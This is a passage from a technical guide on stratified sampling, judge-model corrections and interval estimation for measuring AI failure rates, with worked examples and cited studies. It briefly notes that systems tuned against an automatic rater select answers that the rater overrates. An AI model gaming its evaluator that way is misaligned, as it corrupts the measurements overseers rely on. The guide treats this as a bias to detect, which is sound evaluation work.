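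|---|---|
| All sampled questions tagged medical | 22% |
| The same, leaving out those that are not medical | 25% |
| All sampled medical questions, counted equally | 26% |
| All sampled medical questions, with original weights | 34% |

Removing the false positives helps only slightly, because the harder questions are still missing. Adding the ten that the tagger missed also helps little if they count the same as the rest, because each sampled question with the medical tag represents five in the pool, while each of the others represents 45.

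The repair is to define the topic by the reviewer's judgement and keep the weight from the original stratum. Let w_i be the weight N_g/n_g of sampled item i, let z_i be 1 if the item really belongs to the topic and 0 if not, and let y_i be its outcome. Then

R̂ = Σ w_i × z_i × y_i / Σ w_i × z_i

In the example this is (40 × 5 + 5 × 45)/(160 × 5 + 10 × 45) = 425/1,250, or 34%. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, and their ratio is nearly unbiased if the sample is large enough.

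Wickham, Stehman and colleagues (2023), in *Thematic accuracy assessment of the NLCD 2019 land cover*, used a formula of this type to check the official land-cover map of the United States. A classifier had made the map from satellite images. The 22 strata were the map's classes, including seven types of change such as forest loss. An experienced interpreter assigned a class to each of 3,245 sampled points without seeing the map's label. The map was right for about 77.5% of the country's area. For most types of change, it found less than half of the area that had changed, so an analysis limited to the mapped changes would miss most of the real ones.

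An evaluation team could copy two features of their procedure. The first is hiding the tag from reviewers, which makes them less likely to simply agree with it. The second is allowing a second acceptable class, which the interpreter gave for 43% of the points. Counting a match with either class raised the map's accuracy to 87.1%. Topics can be just as ambiguous, and if a reviewer misjudges the topic, the error biases the topic rate in a way that weights cannot correct.

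Stehman, a co-author of that assessment, has also published the formulas for using a sample stratified by one map to assess another. Likewise, if an evaluation team stratifies its sample by one model's tags and later gets a better tagger, it can report results by the new topics without buying the labels again, as long as it has kept the old strata and weights.

Wrong tags also bias the count of items in a topic. Counting tags would put 10% of the pool in medicine, but the true figure is 12.5%, because 200 of the 1,000 tagged questions are false positives and the tags miss another 450 medical questions. Olofsson calls the equivalent mistake in map-making "pixel-counting", and reports that nearly all articles on land change in two leading journals between 2005 and 2010 ignored the resulting bias. In the Brazilian study, counting the area that each map labelled as forest gave estimates from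 28% to 78%, and 100% in one case where the threshold was so low that everything counted as forest. When McRoberts and colleagues used the maps only as strata, they got estimates between 43% and 47%.

### When a topic rate needs the original weights

Keeping the weights reduces precision, and sometimes it is unnecessary. Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues (2021), in *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata*, examined this in a survey of patients' trust in the health system. To get enough answers from ethnic minorities, the survey's organisers stratified patients by the race and ethnicity in hospital records. Patients then reported their own race and ethnicity in the survey. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, self-reports matched the record for about 94% of respondents recorded as White or Black, but for only 53% of those recorded as Hispanic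 and 28% of those recorded as "Other".

The errors were also related to the answers. Among respondents recorded as Hispanic, 61% of those who did not trust the health system described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 49% of those who trusted it.

Mitani and colleagues simulated surveys with known answers to see what this does to an analysis. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 500 people from each of five recorded groups and compared the odds of trusting the system across self-described groups. The true odds for Asian patients were 0.61 times those for White patients. The table shows their average results converted to the same scale.

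| Analysis | Asian odds relative to White | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the strata | 0.44 | 68% |
| Adjusting for the recorded group | 0.12 | 0% |
| Using the original sampling weights | 0.59 | 92% |

Adjusting for the recorded group gave by far the worst result, though it seems like the responsible thing to do. When the recording errors depend on the outcome, they sort people into recorded groups partly by their answers, which distorts comparisons within each group. An evaluation team would make the same mistake if it put both the model's tag and the true topic into a regression to explain failures.

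When the simulated errors did not depend on the answers, all three analyses gave nearly unbiased results, and the one that ignored the strata was the most precise. On the regression's log scale, the standard error for the Asian group was 0.21 without weights and 0.27 with them. Mitani and colleagues therefore recommend dropping the weights if the error rates look similar for both outcomes. In an evaluation, this similarity is hard to check when the sample contains only ten missed medical questions, so keeping the weights is usually safer.

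Even with these bad records, stratifying made estimates for small groups much more precise. A simple random sample of the same size, 2,500 people, contained only about 25 Asian patients and gave a standard error of about 0.8, three times that of the weighted stratified sample. The advantage gradually disappeared as Mitani and colleagues increased the share of wrong records towards one half.

### A few missed items with large weights

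The repaired topic rate can be very imprecise. In the medical example, its standard error is about 6.2 percentage points. About 90% of the variance comes from the stratum of 9,000 questions without the medical tag, where the sample includes only about ten medical questions and each represents 45 questions. One more failure among those ten would raise the estimate by almost 4 points.

This problem is well known in deforestation measurement, where the map usually labels one huge stratum as intact forest and a small one as cleared. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates*, point out that a few cleared sites in the intact stratum can make the estimate so uncertain that a country cannot show that deforestation has fallen. The country may then lose international payments that depend on this evidence.

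They recommend splitting the large stratum. Missed clearings tend to be close to mapped ones, so surveyors can make the band of forest around mapped clearings a separate stratum and sample it more heavily. They still sample the remaining forest, where clearings are rare.

A similar split is possible for the medical questions. Suppose the tagger also gives its second choice of topic, and "medical" is the second choice for 1,000 of the 9,000 questions. If 400 of the 450 missed questions are among them, the team can take 100 questions from this borderline stratum and 100 from the other 8,000. With the same 400 labels in total, the standard error falls from 6.2 to about 4.1 points. The team has to make the split before sampling, or at least without looking at the outcomes, but the split can be valid even if it is inaccurate.

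### Pools with tags for only some items

Sometimes part of the pool has no tags, perhaps because the tagger timed out or refused to answer, or because the team merged an old tagged dataset with a new untagged one. The simplest solution is to make "untagged" its own stratum. Every item then belongs to exactly one stratum of known size, so the proof at the start of this section applies unchanged.

If the untagged items are a random fraction u of the pool, their failure rate equals the overall rate, and they add nothing to the variance between strata. The tagged strata keep their own failure rates, but their sizes are multiplied by 1 − u, and so is the saving. Filling in the missing tags with random guesses would reduce the saving further, multiplying it by (1 − u)², because the guesses would also put wrong items in strata that were correct.

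| Share without a reliable tag | Labels with an untagged stratum | Labels with random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,295 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,528 | 1,721 |

A tagger should therefore be able to answer "unsure". This helps only if the tagger gives that answer for items it would otherwise tag more or less at random, since even a poor guess contains some information.

The untagged items are often not a random part of the pool. If a tagger times out on very long tasks, and the tested model also tends to fail those, then a missing tag predicts failure and the untagged items form a useful stratum. Dropping them would therefore bias the estimate. Suppose the model's true failure rate on the coding pool is 27.5%, and the untagged items make up 20% of the pool and have a failure rate of 60%. The model then fails 19.4% of the remaining tasks, and a team that sampled only those would report 19.4%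 for the whole pool.

Tags may also be missing because they cost money, as with a judge that needs several long calls per response. The team can then draw a large random sample of n′ items, tag only those, and choose n of them for human labels in proportion to the tagged strata. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* lists it among the ways to reach groups whose members the investigator cannot identify in advance. The stratum shares are now estimates from the n′ tagged items, and the variance is approximately

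V = (between part)/n′ + (within part)/n

For the coding tasks, the team would need about 1,350 labels if it tagged 5,000 items from a very large pool, and about 1,186 if it tagged 20,000. Tagging the whole pool would reduce this only to 1,140, so tagging more than 20,000 items would save few labels.

As in a fully tagged pool, wrong tags here move variance from the between part to the within part, which the team can reduce only by buying human labels. The US National Academies warn of this problem in household surveys that select people by their answers to an earlier survey. If people misreport their income in the earlier survey, stratifying by income makes the later selection less efficient.

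Incomplete and inaccurate records can still be worth using. *Efficient Use of Commercial Lists in U.S. Household Sampling* examined address lists sold with details such as residents' ages, which are often missing or wrong. The lists made it cheaper to find some of the groups the survey wanted, but not others.

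## Dividing the label budget when the variance guesses may be wrong

Under proportional allocation, wrong tags can eliminate the benefit of stratifying, but with large strata they cannot make the design worse than simple random sampling. Neyman allocation can do worse, because it depends on each stratum's standard deviation, which the team has to guess before it has any labels. If the guess for a large stratum is much too low, that stratum gets too few labels, and the estimate can be less precise than one from a simple random sample. The estimate is still unbiased, provided the team fixes the quotas before it sees any outcomes.

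### A safe stratum that is less safe than it looks

Suppose a tagger marks 95% of a large pool of responses as safe. The team believes 0.01% of these are harmful, but the true rate is 1%. Of the remaining 5%, 30% are harmful, as the team expects. The overall harmful rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 2.45%. The table shows how the team might divide 1,000 labels.

| Design | Safe labels | Other labels | Variance ratio |
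|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 950 | about 50 | 1 |
| Proportional allocation | 950 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Neyman allocation, true rates | 805 | 195 | 0.58 |
| Neyman allocation, believed rates | 293 | 707 | 1.31 |

In the last row, the team believes that the safe stratum has a standard deviation of √(0.0001 × 0.9999), or 0.01, when it is really 0.0995. The safe stratum therefore gets only 29% of the labels, and the variance times n is

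0.95² × 0.0099/0.293 + 0.05² × 0.21/0.707 = 0.0305 + 0.0007 = 0.0312

compared with 0.0239 for simple random sampling. Almost all of it comes from the stratum that the team thought it could neglect. If the team's beliefs had been right, the variance ratio would have been 0.07.

The 293 responses labeled from the safe stratum include about three harmful ones on average, and each one raises the overall estimate by 0.32 percentage points. About one sample in 19 contains no harmful responses. From such a sample, the team would report a rate of about 1.5%, and its labels would seem to confirm that the stratum is safe.

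Guessing a variance too high does much less damage than guessing it too low. In the next table, the true rates stay the same and only the team's belief about the safe stratum changes.

| Believed harmful rate, safe stratum | Safe labels out of 1,000 | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 116 | 3.25 |
| 0.01% | 293 | 1.31 |
| 0.1% | 567 | 0.71 |
| 1% (correct) | 805 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 926 | 0.70 |
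| 50% | 954 | 0.87 |

A guess at the rate that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction still gives a better design than proportional allocation. The harm from an underestimate has no limit, but the worst possible overestimate is 50%, where a yes-or-no outcome varies most, and even that guess gives a better design than simple random sampling.

A general formula explains this pattern. Let r_h be the fraction of the labels that stratum h gets, and r*_h the fraction it would get under correct Neyman allocation. The extra variance, as a proportion of the lowest possible variance, is

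Σ (r_h − r*_h)² / r_h

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, derives the two-group version of this formula for experiments that divide people between a treatment and a control, which is the same problem as dividing labels between two strata. Because r_h is in the denominator, giving a stratum far too few labels raises the variance sharply. Because of the square, small departures from the best quotas barely raise it, so a team can get most of the gain without using exactly the best quotas. In the example, quotas halfway between the proportional and the correct Neyman quotas give a variance ratio of 0.61, close to the best possible 0.58.

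*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that in an experiment with two groups, the ideal split can at most halve the variance of an equal split, while a split based on bad estimates can increase it without limit. With unequal strata, the possible gain is larger but still limited. The variance under proportional allocation can be up to 1 divided by the smallest stratum's share times the minimum, or 20 times the minimum in the example.

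### Quotas from a judge's probabilities

The standard deviations could come from the judge model's predicted outcomes, as Fisch and colleagues proposed. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their study of judge scores. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the average score in a stratum is s̄, the guessed standard deviation is √(s̄(1 − s̄)). When ties are possible, the guess must use the separate probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss, because outcomes with the same average score can have different variances. For example, a guaranteed tie and an even chance of winning or losing both give an average score of 0.5, but the guaranteed tie has no variance.

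On AttributedQA, each of the 19 systems had ten score strata of 100 answers and a budget of 250 labels. Compared with proportional quotas in the same strata, the judge-based quotas lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems and raised it for six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

Liu and colleagues examined one system near each extreme. For the system RTR-2, people gave every answer in the five lowest-scoring strata the same verdict. Proportional allocation puts half of the labels in those strata, where they provide almost no information. The judge's scores correctly implied low variance there, so the judge-based quotas moved labels to strata where the verdicts differed.

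For Post + reranking, the system mentioned earlier, people found only 77% of the answers with near-perfect scores to be supported. The judge-based rule cut that top stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. The stratum has 100 answers, so its contribution to the variance is proportional to 1/n_h − 1/100, and the cut increased it more than sixfold.

The failure probably occurred because this system used the automatic checker to rerank its answers, as did the system with the second-largest increase, 51.3%. Choosing answers with high scores also selects those the checker overrates. Fisch and colleagues warn that automatic raters can become much more biased when developers tune a model to score well with them. A team should therefore be especially wary of judge-based quotas when the tested system has already used the same judge.

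Liu and colleagues also changed the judge's confidence without changing the strata. They raised each outcome's probability to the power 1/T and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With T = 0.5, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94, and with T = 2 it becomes 0.67. Across 27 combinations of dataset, target and judge, sharpening the probabilities with T = 0.5 increased the error in 26, and softening them with T = 2 reduced it in 20.

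Softening moved the quotas closer to proportional in 25 of the 27 cases. In one case it lowered the error even though it made the judge's average predictions less accurate, so part of the benefit may come from less extreme quotas. In the rare-failure example, T = 2 would turn the believed rate of 0.01% into 0.99%, almost exactly the true rate. The match is a coincidence, but the size of the change shows how strongly softening affects very small probabilities.

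On many pools, unequal allocation could reduce the error only slightly. Liu and colleagues used the complete human labels to find the best possible quotas. For AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, these would have lowered the error by only 1% to 3.3%, so it made little sense to risk unequal allocation. The possible reduction on AttributedQA was 8% to 69%. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the judge-based quotas lowered the error by 7.1%, out of a possible 11.1%, when a quarter of the pool was labeled. The reduction was 2.6% when only 5% was labeled.

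Liu and colleagues (a different group) used a more cautious formula in their study of academic questions, and it worked well. They guessed the standard deviation in each stratum from how much the smaller model's ten answers to each question agreed, then added 0.75 to every guess before setting the quotas. The original guesses cannot exceed 0.5, so the stratum with the lowest guess always gets at least 60% (0.75/1.25) as many labels per question as the one with the highest.

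The cautious quotas gave an average variance ratio of 0.837, compared with the 0.914 given earlier for proportional quotas and 0.828 for correct Neyman quotas, so they achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement. Any constant from 0.5 to 1 gave nearly the same result. A constant of 5 makes the quotas almost proportional, so the ratio should have been close to 0.914, but it was 0.876. Differences of a few points may therefore be noise.

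### Learning the variances from a pilot

A team that doesn't trust the judge can use part of its label budget for a pilot, a first round of labels to estimate the standard deviations. This adds a round of annotation, and a small pilot is least reliable for rare failures. In the example, a proportional pilot of 100 labels would put 95 in the safe stratum. If 1% of the responses in that stratum are harmful, 38% of such pilots (0.99⁹⁵) would include none of them. The stratum's estimated variance would then be zero, and the Neyman formula would give it none of the remaining labels.

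Following a small pilot can be worse than ignoring it, even without such extreme results. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, Cai and Rafi calculate that an equal split is better unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the threshold is 1.23. For comparison, strata with failure rates of 50% and 20% have standard deviations that differ by a factor of 1.25.

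Pilot samples need to be larger when the outcome has high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and about 98 for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 1%. The strata where Neyman allocation could save the most labels are therefore also the ones whose variance is hardest to estimate.

Yamin's remedy is to calculate a confidence interval for each standard deviation and put its midpoint into the Neyman formula. If 95 labels from the safe stratum turn up nothing harmful, the harmful rate there could still be as high as 3.1% (with 95% confidence). The standard deviation could then be anywhere from zero to 0.17, with a midpoint of 0.087. If the team knows the other stratum's standard deviation, using this midpoint gives the safe stratum 78% of the labels, close to the ideal 80%.

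Yamin compared the methods in simulations based on four field experiments. In the stratified design, an allocation that ignored the pilot had up to 5.6% more variance than the ideal one. Exactly following the estimates from a pilot of 30 observations raised the average loss to 72%. In every design, the midpoint rule was at most 0.09 percentage points worse than ignoring the pilot, and with a pilot of 500 it achieved 47% of the possible gain. Yamin suggests roughly n^(2/3) pilot observations for a total budget of n, or 100 out of 1,000.

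Instead of having one pilot, a team can update its estimates after every label. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, choose the stratum for the next label by the largest value of

W_h² × (σ̂_h² + c√(ln n / n_h)) / (n_h(n_h + 1))

where σ̂_h² is the variance estimated so far and c is a constant. The square-root term is an allowance for uncertainty. It keeps a stratum in play when its first few labels all agree, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. With c = 1 and the true variances in place of estimates, this rule would end with about 897 safe labels and 103 others in the example, for a variance ratio of 0.63.

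Yu and colleagues prove that the loss from not knowing the variances is at most of order k ln n / n², where k is the number of strata and n is the sample size. Since the estimate's variance falls as 1/n, the loss becomes unimportant in a large enough sample. Their measure of loss covers only variance, so it omits the bias that adaptive quotas can introduce.

### Counting the pilot labels in the final estimate

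The bias arises because the pilot's weight in the estimate depends on its results. Suppose the team labels 95 responses from the "safe" stratum and labels another 700 only if it finds a failure. If the pilot finds none, the estimate for the stratum stays at zero. If it finds one or more, the new labels pull the estimate back towards the true rate of 1%. Only the high estimates get corrected, so the average estimate is 0.66% instead of 1%.

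This rule is extreme. The notstatschat blog post *Changing strata mid-stream* argues that the bias is usually small if every stratum has a reasonable number of labels. It adds that splitting a stratum after the first wave is safe, but merging strata that the team sampled at different rates can bias the estimate, because the merged stratum no longer records which items were more likely to be selected.

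In their pilot experiments, the Liu group that studied judge scores spent a fifth of the labels on a proportional pilot and compared ways of combining it with the rest. One method lets each pilot label count only for its own item and uses the new labels to represent all the others. This is unbiased, but it wastes information. Even when the final quotas are proportional, the variance is higher by a factor of

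(1 − P/N) / (1 − P/L)

where P is the number of pilot labels, L the total number of labels and N the size of the pool. With 50 pilot labels, 250 in total and 1,000 answers, this is 0.95/0.80, an increase of 19%. The simplest alternative is pooling, which averages all the labels in a stratum equally. It avoids this loss but allows the bias described above, which reached 1.83 percentage points for one system.

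With quotas learned from the pilot, pooling gave a lower error than a one-round proportional sample for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, while the unbiased method did so for none. A third method, also unbiased, averages the unbiased estimate with the mean of the pilot labels alone, using weights fixed before anyone sees the pilot's outcomes. It gave a lower error than the proportional sample for one system.

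The next table compares quota rules with pooled labels. Every row after the first starts with the same proportional pilot. The last two rows are approximate because they combine ratios that Liu and colleagues report separately.

| How the quotas were set | Systems with lower error than proportional | Largest reduction | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-based, no pilot | 13 of 19 | 49.5% | 71.7% |
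| Pilot, then judge-based | 17 of 19 | 51% | 25% |
| Pilot, then learned | 14 of 19 | 48% | 97% |
| Pilot, then average of learned and judge-based | 17 of 19 | 55% | 26% |
| Pilot, then average of learned and proportional | 17 of 19 | 38% | 6% |

The second row does not use the pilot's outcomes, so a team could get the same result in one round by dividing a fifth of its labels proportionally and the rest by the judge's probabilities. Dividing that fifth proportionally removed most of the damage to Post + reranking, and 17 systems benefited instead of 13.

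Learning the quotas from the pilot did worse than this fixed rule for every system. Averaging the learned quotas with the judge-based ones did better than the fixed rule for 17 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4%, but in only one of the eight preference comparisons. Averaging with proportional quotas reduced the gain somewhat but nearly eliminated the large losses. When quotas are learned, ordinary 95% intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time.

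### Choosing single responses by predicted uncertainty

Some methods dispense with strata and give each response its own chance of being labelled. If response i has judge score s_i, outcome y_i and selection probability π_i, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × [Σ s_i + Σ (y_i − s_i)/π_i]

where the first sum covers the whole pool and the second only the labelled responses. The second sum corrects the judge's average. As in sampling in proportion to size, dividing by π_i keeps it unbiased as long as no probability is zero. If the team decides independently whether to label each response, the variance is

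V = (1/N²) × Σ (y_i − s_i)² × (1/π_i − 1)

The variance of the estimate is lowest when π_i, the probability of labeling item i, is proportional to the expected size of the judge's error on that item, so the team should label most often where the judge is least certain.

An overconfident judge is even more dangerous here than in setting quotas. A harmful response with a score near zero and a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the estimated number of harmful responses if the team selects it. In a pool of 1,000, that single label raises the estimated rate by 10 percentage points. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in survey data, where choosing people by a poorly trained model's uncertainty gave less precise estimates than choosing them uniformly. When they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to select texts for human annotation,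 the intervals were also often wide.

Their remedy is to multiply π^(1−ρ) by u^ρ, where u is the uniform probability, and rescale the result to fit the budget. If u is 0.25 and π is 0.01, setting ρ to 0.5 raises the probability to 0.05 before rescaling, so a surprising label counts for 20 responses instead of 100. The method uses a first batch of labels to check how reliable the uncertainty scores are, and sets a larger ρ if they are poor. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this mixture was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or the original method, and was sometimes much better than both.

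The study of judge scores by Liu and colleagues tested the mixture on AttributedQA. The mixture beat uniform sampling with the same pilot and correction for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten score strata for only four. An earlier version without the mixture, limited to 250 labels, beat that proportional sampling for seven. Adjusting for the actual number of labels used did not change either count.

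The two comparisons differ because the uniform version is a weak baseline. Dividing one set of published ratios by the other shows that its error was 12% to 32% higher than that of the proportional strata, typically 21%. Selecting uncertain responses typically reduced the uniform version's error by 13%, which was not enough to match the proportional strata. Part of the remaining gap comes from the pilot, whose 32 labels represent only themselves. By the formula above, this raises the error by about 11%.

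Another likely cause is that the correction uses the judge's scores without adjusting them. If the judge rates every answer 0.2 too high, this increases (y_i − s_i)² but leaves score strata unchanged. Strata also fix how many high-scoring and low-scoring answers the team labels. On AttributedQA without the correction, the effect of selecting individual answers within proportional strata ranged from a 5% reduction in error to a 1% increase, so little remained to gain after stratifying.

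The method can also exceed the label budget because it controls only the expected number of labels. It went over the budget of 250 in about 48% of runs.

The other Liu group similarly found, in experiments on four benchmarks, that two methods with individual item weights failed to beat uniform sampling, even after they improved the uncertainty measure. They attribute this to the weights, which magnify every case where the small model is confident and the tested model fails. They therefore switched to strata, giving all items in a stratum the same weight.

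### A procedure for setting the quotas

The evidence supports the following order of decisions for a team that wants one overall rate.

1. Start with proportional quotas in score strata. Liu and colleagues recommend this when a team has no relevant human labels from earlier work.
2. Calculate what the best unequal quotas would save over a plausible range of failure rates. If the answer is only a few per cent, keep the proportional quotas.
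3. If the possible saving is large, calculate Neyman quotas from cautious rates. For a stratum tagged safe, use the highest failure rate that earlier human labels leave plausible, not the judge's average score. Where earlier labels exist, test the quotas on them first.
4. Give every stratum at least half of its proportional quota. Whatever the true rates are, the variance then cannot exceed twice the variance under proportional allocation.
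5. Give each stratum tagged safe enough labels for a clean result to be informative. If m labels show no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. To keep the stratum's possible contribution to the overall rate below t, the team needs at least 3W_h/t labels there.
6. Buy a pilot only if the budget can provide a useful number of labels in every stratum. Decide beforehand how the pilot labels will count, and average the learned quotas with the proportional ones.
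7. Fix the final quotas before drawing the sample they govern, and weight each stratum by its share of the pool.

Yamin objects that no single minimum suits every case, because a high one wastes labels when the evidence is good and a low one gives little protection. In the rare-failure example, with 1,000 labels, step 4 requires at least 475 in the safe stratum. To rule out a hidden contribution of more than half a percentage point, step 5 requires 3 × 0.95/0.005, or 570 labels in that stratum.

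Suppose the team still believes the rate is 0.01% and so gives the safe stratum only this minimum of 570. The minimum lowers the variance ratio from 1.31 to 0.71 if the true rate is 1%, but raises it from 0.07 to 0.09 if the true rate is 0.01%.

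## Turning the labels into an estimate, an interval and a ranking

With the stratified estimate described earlier, the judge scores only influence which responses people label. A team can also use the scores to adjust the estimate, a method statisticians call prediction-powered inference.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge model gives 10,000 responses an average harm score of 15%. People label a simple random sample of 400 and find 22% harmful, while the judge's average for the same 400 is 16%. That is 6 points too low, so the team adds 6 points to the judge's 15% average for all 10,000 responses and reports 21%.

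The same sum can be written as 22% − (16% − 15%). By the judge's scores, the sample looks 1 point more harmful than the pool, and the correction removes that point. In general, if ȳ is the average human label and s̄ the average score,

p̂ = ȳ + b × (s̄_pool − s̄_sample)

where b was 1 in the example. For any b fixed in advance the estimate is unbiased, however bad the judge is, because the sample's average score is right on average. Its variance is the variance of y − b × s, divided by n. As Fisch and colleagues point out, this can be larger than the variance of the labels alone, so it is better to adapt b to the quality of the scores. The best b is the covariance of labels and scores divided by the variance of the scores. It removes a fraction r² of the variance, where r is the correlation between the two.

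Stratifying by score, like the correction, removes the variance that the scores explain, so the benefits of the two methods overlap. A stratified sample already has nearly the right mix of high and low scores, so the correction can adjust only for the small score differences within strata. The table shows this for the ideal judge described earlier, whose scores are the true failure probabilities and are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

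| Score strata | Variance removed by strata | Further reduction from correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 32% | 2.0% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.5% | 33.3% |

Real pools follow the same pattern. In their study of judge scores, Liu and colleagues used the complete human labels to find the best possible b for each of the ten strata. Even with these values, correction removed only a further 1.00% to 5.27% of the error.

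A team has to estimate b from its own sample, which can add more error than the correction removes. When Liu and colleagues fitted a separate b in every stratum, the error on the preference data rose by 3% to 9%. With one b for each natural group, such as a task type, it rose by at most 1%. On AttributedQA, the shared b changed the error by between −3% and +1%.

Without score strata, a simple linear correction reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. After stratification into ten bins, the same correction changed the error by less than 1% in either direction. A team that bought its labels before it had a judge can therefore still recover much of the saving by applying the correction.

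### When the judge's verdict replaces the human label

In all of these estimates, people decide the outcomes of the sampled items. If the team uses the judge's verdicts instead, the estimate is biased, and no sampling method can fix that.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the true accuracy is p, the judge reports

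0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6 × p

| True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +24 points | −2 points | 42% |
| 50% | +15 points | −5 points | 60% |
| 75% | +7.5 points | −7.5 points | 75% |
| 90% | +3 points | −9 points | 84% |

The judge scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, and it shrinks every real difference between models to 60% of its size. This factor, called Youden's J, is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

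A judge's small error rates matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of those and 3% of the harmless ones. It flags 0.9% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%, of all responses, and about three quarters of the flagged responses are harmless. Running the judge on every response in the pool eliminates sampling error but still gives an estimate of 3.9%. Better strata would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

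A faulty answer key has a similar effect. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that has memorised the key scores 100%. Reviewers who check answers against the same key will repeat its mistakes, so their labels can't be used to detect them. Somebody has to work out the answers to a random sample of questions without using the key.

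### What a human-labelled subsample can correct

If people label a random sample of the pool correctly, the team can adjust the judge's verdicts in the same way as its scores, by adding the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. This requires no assumption about which mistakes the judge makes.

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works backwards from the judge's error rates:

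p̂ = (share the judge accepts − false positive rate) / J

For the judge in the table, a reported 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%. Lee and colleagues favour this method because it remains valid when the labelled answers come from an earlier test on which the models did better or worse, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both tests. Adding the average difference would then give a biased estimate, because that difference depends on how many answers are right.

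Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Suppose people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers to measure this judge's error rates, and the judge then grades an unlimited number of answers. At a true accuracy of 50%, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points. Labelling 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would give a smaller standard error of 3.5 points.

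Lee and colleagues derive how good a judge must be for this correction to beat human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time if the true rate is 50%. The requirement rises to 93% if the true rate is 10%, and to 99% if it is 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

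Prediction correction handles a bad judge better, because the best b approaches zero and the estimate then depends mostly on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and found prediction correction more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

The older formula is especially unreliable for rare outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI reviewers, used it to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs taken from peer reviews were similar. In a check against known answers, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. If the classifier flags less than 3.2% of a larger set, the formula gives a negative number, which the study replaces with zero. If it flags 5%, the corrected rate is 2.2%. But 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a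 false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so the true rate could be between 0% and 5%. A team measuring a rare failure this way needs many human labels on harmless responses to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. The range is a 75% credible interval. This is fairly narrow, which reduces the variance of the estimate, but the range will sometimes exclude the true error rates and bias the estimate. With separate error rates in each stratum, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative tested, and the gains were largest when there were few labels.

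### Sharing one correction between models

A team comparing several models could measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Mistral Large was the judge. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's estimated accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

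| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction correction, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

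In biology, the shared correction made Gemma appear to trail Qwen by 33 points, with an interval that seemed conclusive, when Gemma actually had a small lead. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model took twice as many labels and removed the false certainty, but the interval was more than 100 points wide. Prediction correction correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead and its interval missed the true value.

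The mathematics results show the risk of checking only J. The judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction made one model look clearly better when the two were practically tied. Fiedler recommends labeling a separate set for each model if the team has the resources.

### Intervals that are too narrow

To set the width of the usual 95% interval, the team calculates the standard error from the same labels as the estimate. This goes wrong when the sample contains none of the rare outcomes.

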